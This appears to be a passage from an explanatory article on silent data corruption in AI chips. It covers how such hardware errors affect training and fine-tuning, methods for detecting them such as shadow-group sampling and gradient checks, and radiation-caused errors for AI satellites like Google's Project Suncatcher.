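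This drift may do little harm. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on a particular task, which is called fine-tuning. On a set of reading questions, models from most of the faulty machines scored about 90 per cent, like the model from the healthy machine, and gave a different answer from it in at most 6.2 per cent of cases. Silent errors on these machines therefore mattered no more than the order of the training data, which developers routinely choose arbitrarily and which changed 6.7 per cent of the answers when it was reshuffled on a healthy machine.

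On one machine, however, the loss jumped shortly before the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question wrong. That is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but early enough for the models to recover, so the damage depended on the timing of the error as well as its size.

Each model in this experiment trained entirely on one faulty machine, which exaggerates the effect. In a large run, many groups of machines each train a copy of the model on different text, and the system averages their gradients after every step. With 100 groups, a 5 per cent error in one group becomes an error of about 0.05 per cent in the average. Averaging doesn't help much against huge errors, because a number that is 10 million too high in one group still makes the average 100,000 too high.

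### Why operators check only part of the work

Tripling all the work would turn a job for 32,000 GPUs into one for 96,000. Meta's run spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training, so all its failures, silent or not, took up at most 5 per cent of it. Even one extra copy of the work would add 100 per cent to the computing required. The 5 per cent figure excludes unnoticed damage to the model, which would have to be very large to justify doubling the computing.

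Each copy of the model in a large training run trains on different text, so the copies' gradients differ even when every chip works. Detecting silent errors by comparison therefore takes extra computation.

Ma and colleagues propose adding one "shadow" group, which repeats the work of a different group at each step and compares the gradients. In a run with 100 groups, the shadow group adds 1 per cent to the computing and checks each group once every 100 steps. A step typically took 20 seconds in Meta's tests. At that rate, a group that made an error at every step would be caught within about half an hour, but one that made an error once in 10,000 steps would take a million steps on average to catch, or about 230 days.

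Mitra and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling because defective chips produce errors repeatedly, so a check that misses one error has further chances to catch the chip. However, checking 1 per cent of the work would take more than 12 years, on average, to detect one error from their median defective AI chip. Sampling therefore quickly finds the chips that produce errors most often, but other methods are needed to find many of the rest.

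Exact comparisons also require healthy hardware to give identical results every time, and training software often gives up this repeatability for speed. Salpekar and colleagues had to switch off a fast method for the attention step and the automatic selection of the quickest routines to compare runs exactly. Meta therefore uses repeatable training to test single servers, not for the main run.

Checking for sudden changes in the loss or in the length of the gradient, calculated like the length of a matrix row, takes much less computation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into models with up to 1.3 billion weights and saw brief jumps in both. Their method flags suspicious changes to the weights and then repeats the latest training step, which limited the damage in their experiments.

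The method cannot catch the smaller errors that Ma and colleagues measured. Suppose the correct gradient has length 1 and the error has length 0.051, the worst case on the faulty machines. If the error is at right angles to the gradient, the corrupted gradient has length √(1² + 0.051²), or 1.0013. The length of the gradient normally varies far more than that from step to step.

Other researchers protect the most sensitive parts of the calculation. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults did lasting harm when they hit the part of the attention step that decides which words are relevant to each other. Repeating that part, along with two measures that need less computation, kept training close to normal and added 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time. The tests used injected faults and two small models. Real defects can produce other patterns of error, so a trial on machines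 like Ma's would be more convincing.

### Which methods work against radiation

Operators on Earth look for a few bad chips and remove them. In orbit, particles strike every chip, and the chip that erred yesterday is no more likely than its neighbours to err tomorrow. Many of the methods lose their value for this reason:

| Method | Against a defective chip | Against upsets |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic tests | Work if the defect shows during the test | Miss nearly all |
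| Checking 1% of the work | Finds the chip eventually | Misses about 99% |
| Repeating work on the same chip | Works if the errors are inconsistent | Works in most cases |
| Repeating work on another chip | Works in most cases | Works in most cases |
| Watching for jumps | Catches large errors | Catches large errors |
| Removing the chip | Solves the problem | Makes no difference |

Checking a 1 per cent sample of results can measure how often upsets cause errors, which would help an operator decide how much protection to pay for, but it cannot protect the other 99 per cent.

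Spacecraft also need the methods for handling defective chips, because radiation causes lasting damage as well as temporary upsets. The weak memory bits on Perseverance repeatedly caused errors, and the rover team isolated them much as data-centre operators isolate a bad machine. Chips can also develop ordinary defects after launch, when nobody can replace them.

Self-tests built into the chip could help with this. Mitra and colleagues describe a design that stores test patterns in flash memory and applies them to one part of a chip while the rest keeps working. The design adds about 1 per cent to the chip's area and power use and slows the chip by about 3 per cent. Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have used versions of the idea. A satellite could run such tests whenever it has power to spare. Radiation could corrupt the stored patterns, so they would need checksums.

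### AI chips in orbit

In November 2025, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100, a GPU that many data centres use for AI. The H100 ran one of Google's AI models in orbit, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). NPR describes no radiation protection and gives no error count. The demonstration shows that the chip survived launch and could work in orbit, but it provides very little evidence about silent errors. If the H100 were as sensitive to radiation as Trillium, it would usually run for weeks without a silent error.

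Google launched its first test satellite for Project Suncatcher, its plan for AI computing in space, on 1 October 2026. Google built the satellite with the satellite company Planet, and it carries four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). It flew on a SpaceX Falcon 9 with other customers' satellites (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, the chips had produced what Beals (2026) calls the first AI response from a data-centre TPU in orbit (*We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

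Google's Gemma 4 model responded with a haiku about space, according to *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026). A poem is a poor test for silent errors because it has no correct answer. If the model always output its most likely next word, engineers could run the same request on an identical chip on Earth and compare the two texts.

杨 writes that the mission's main purpose is to measure bit flips, because a beam test cannot reproduce the radiation, heat and vacuum of orbit together. Neither 杨's report nor NPR's gives error counts or describes how the satellite checks its results.

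The satellite may record very few silent errors. It can run the chips for only about 15 minutes at a time because of heat, according to NPR, or about 20 minutes because of limited power, according to 杨. Four chips as sensitive as Trillium would make about 35 silent errors in a year of continuous work. With 15-minute runs, the total depends on how often Google switches them on:

| Runs a day | Computing time a day | Silent errors expected in a year |
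|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 1.5 |
| 15, about one per orbit | 3 hours 45 minutes | 5.5 |

Even if Google saw six errors, the true average could be anywhere from about 2 to 13. A year in orbit could therefore show that the beam test was badly wrong, but could not check the estimate closely. Google would learn more from errors that the memory detects and corrects, which should be more frequent. It could also use most of the computing time for calculations with known answers.

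The project's leader, Travis Beals, told NPR that the satellite was "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. Google hopes to operate it for a year and to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. Later satellites would carry dozens of TPUs each.

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and SpaceX announced a 72-GPU system for use in orbit. The system has not flown, so it has no error record from orbit. SpaceX has said it expects to start deploying AI satellites as early as 2028, according to NPR.

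Figures from other chips allow a rough estimate of silent errors in such a system. If its 72 GPUs were as sensitive as Trillium and ran all day, they would make about 1.7 silent errors a day. If one GPU in 1,000 had a manufacturing defect that causes silent errors, which is the usual rate, there would also be a 7 per cent chance that at least one of the 72 was defective. Long tests before launch could considerably reduce the risk of sending up a defective GPU, and would be more useful than on Earth because nobody can replace a GPU in orbit.

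Operators would need to check for upsets during normal work. They could probably accept 1.7 errors a day for chat or image labelling, but training would need more protection. Repeating every step would halve the useful output of a satellite whose power and cooling are already scarce. Checks on the gradients, with repeats only after an alarm, would take less computation and look more practical. Only a beam test or a long record from orbit can show whether these checks catch enough of the errors that radiation causes.
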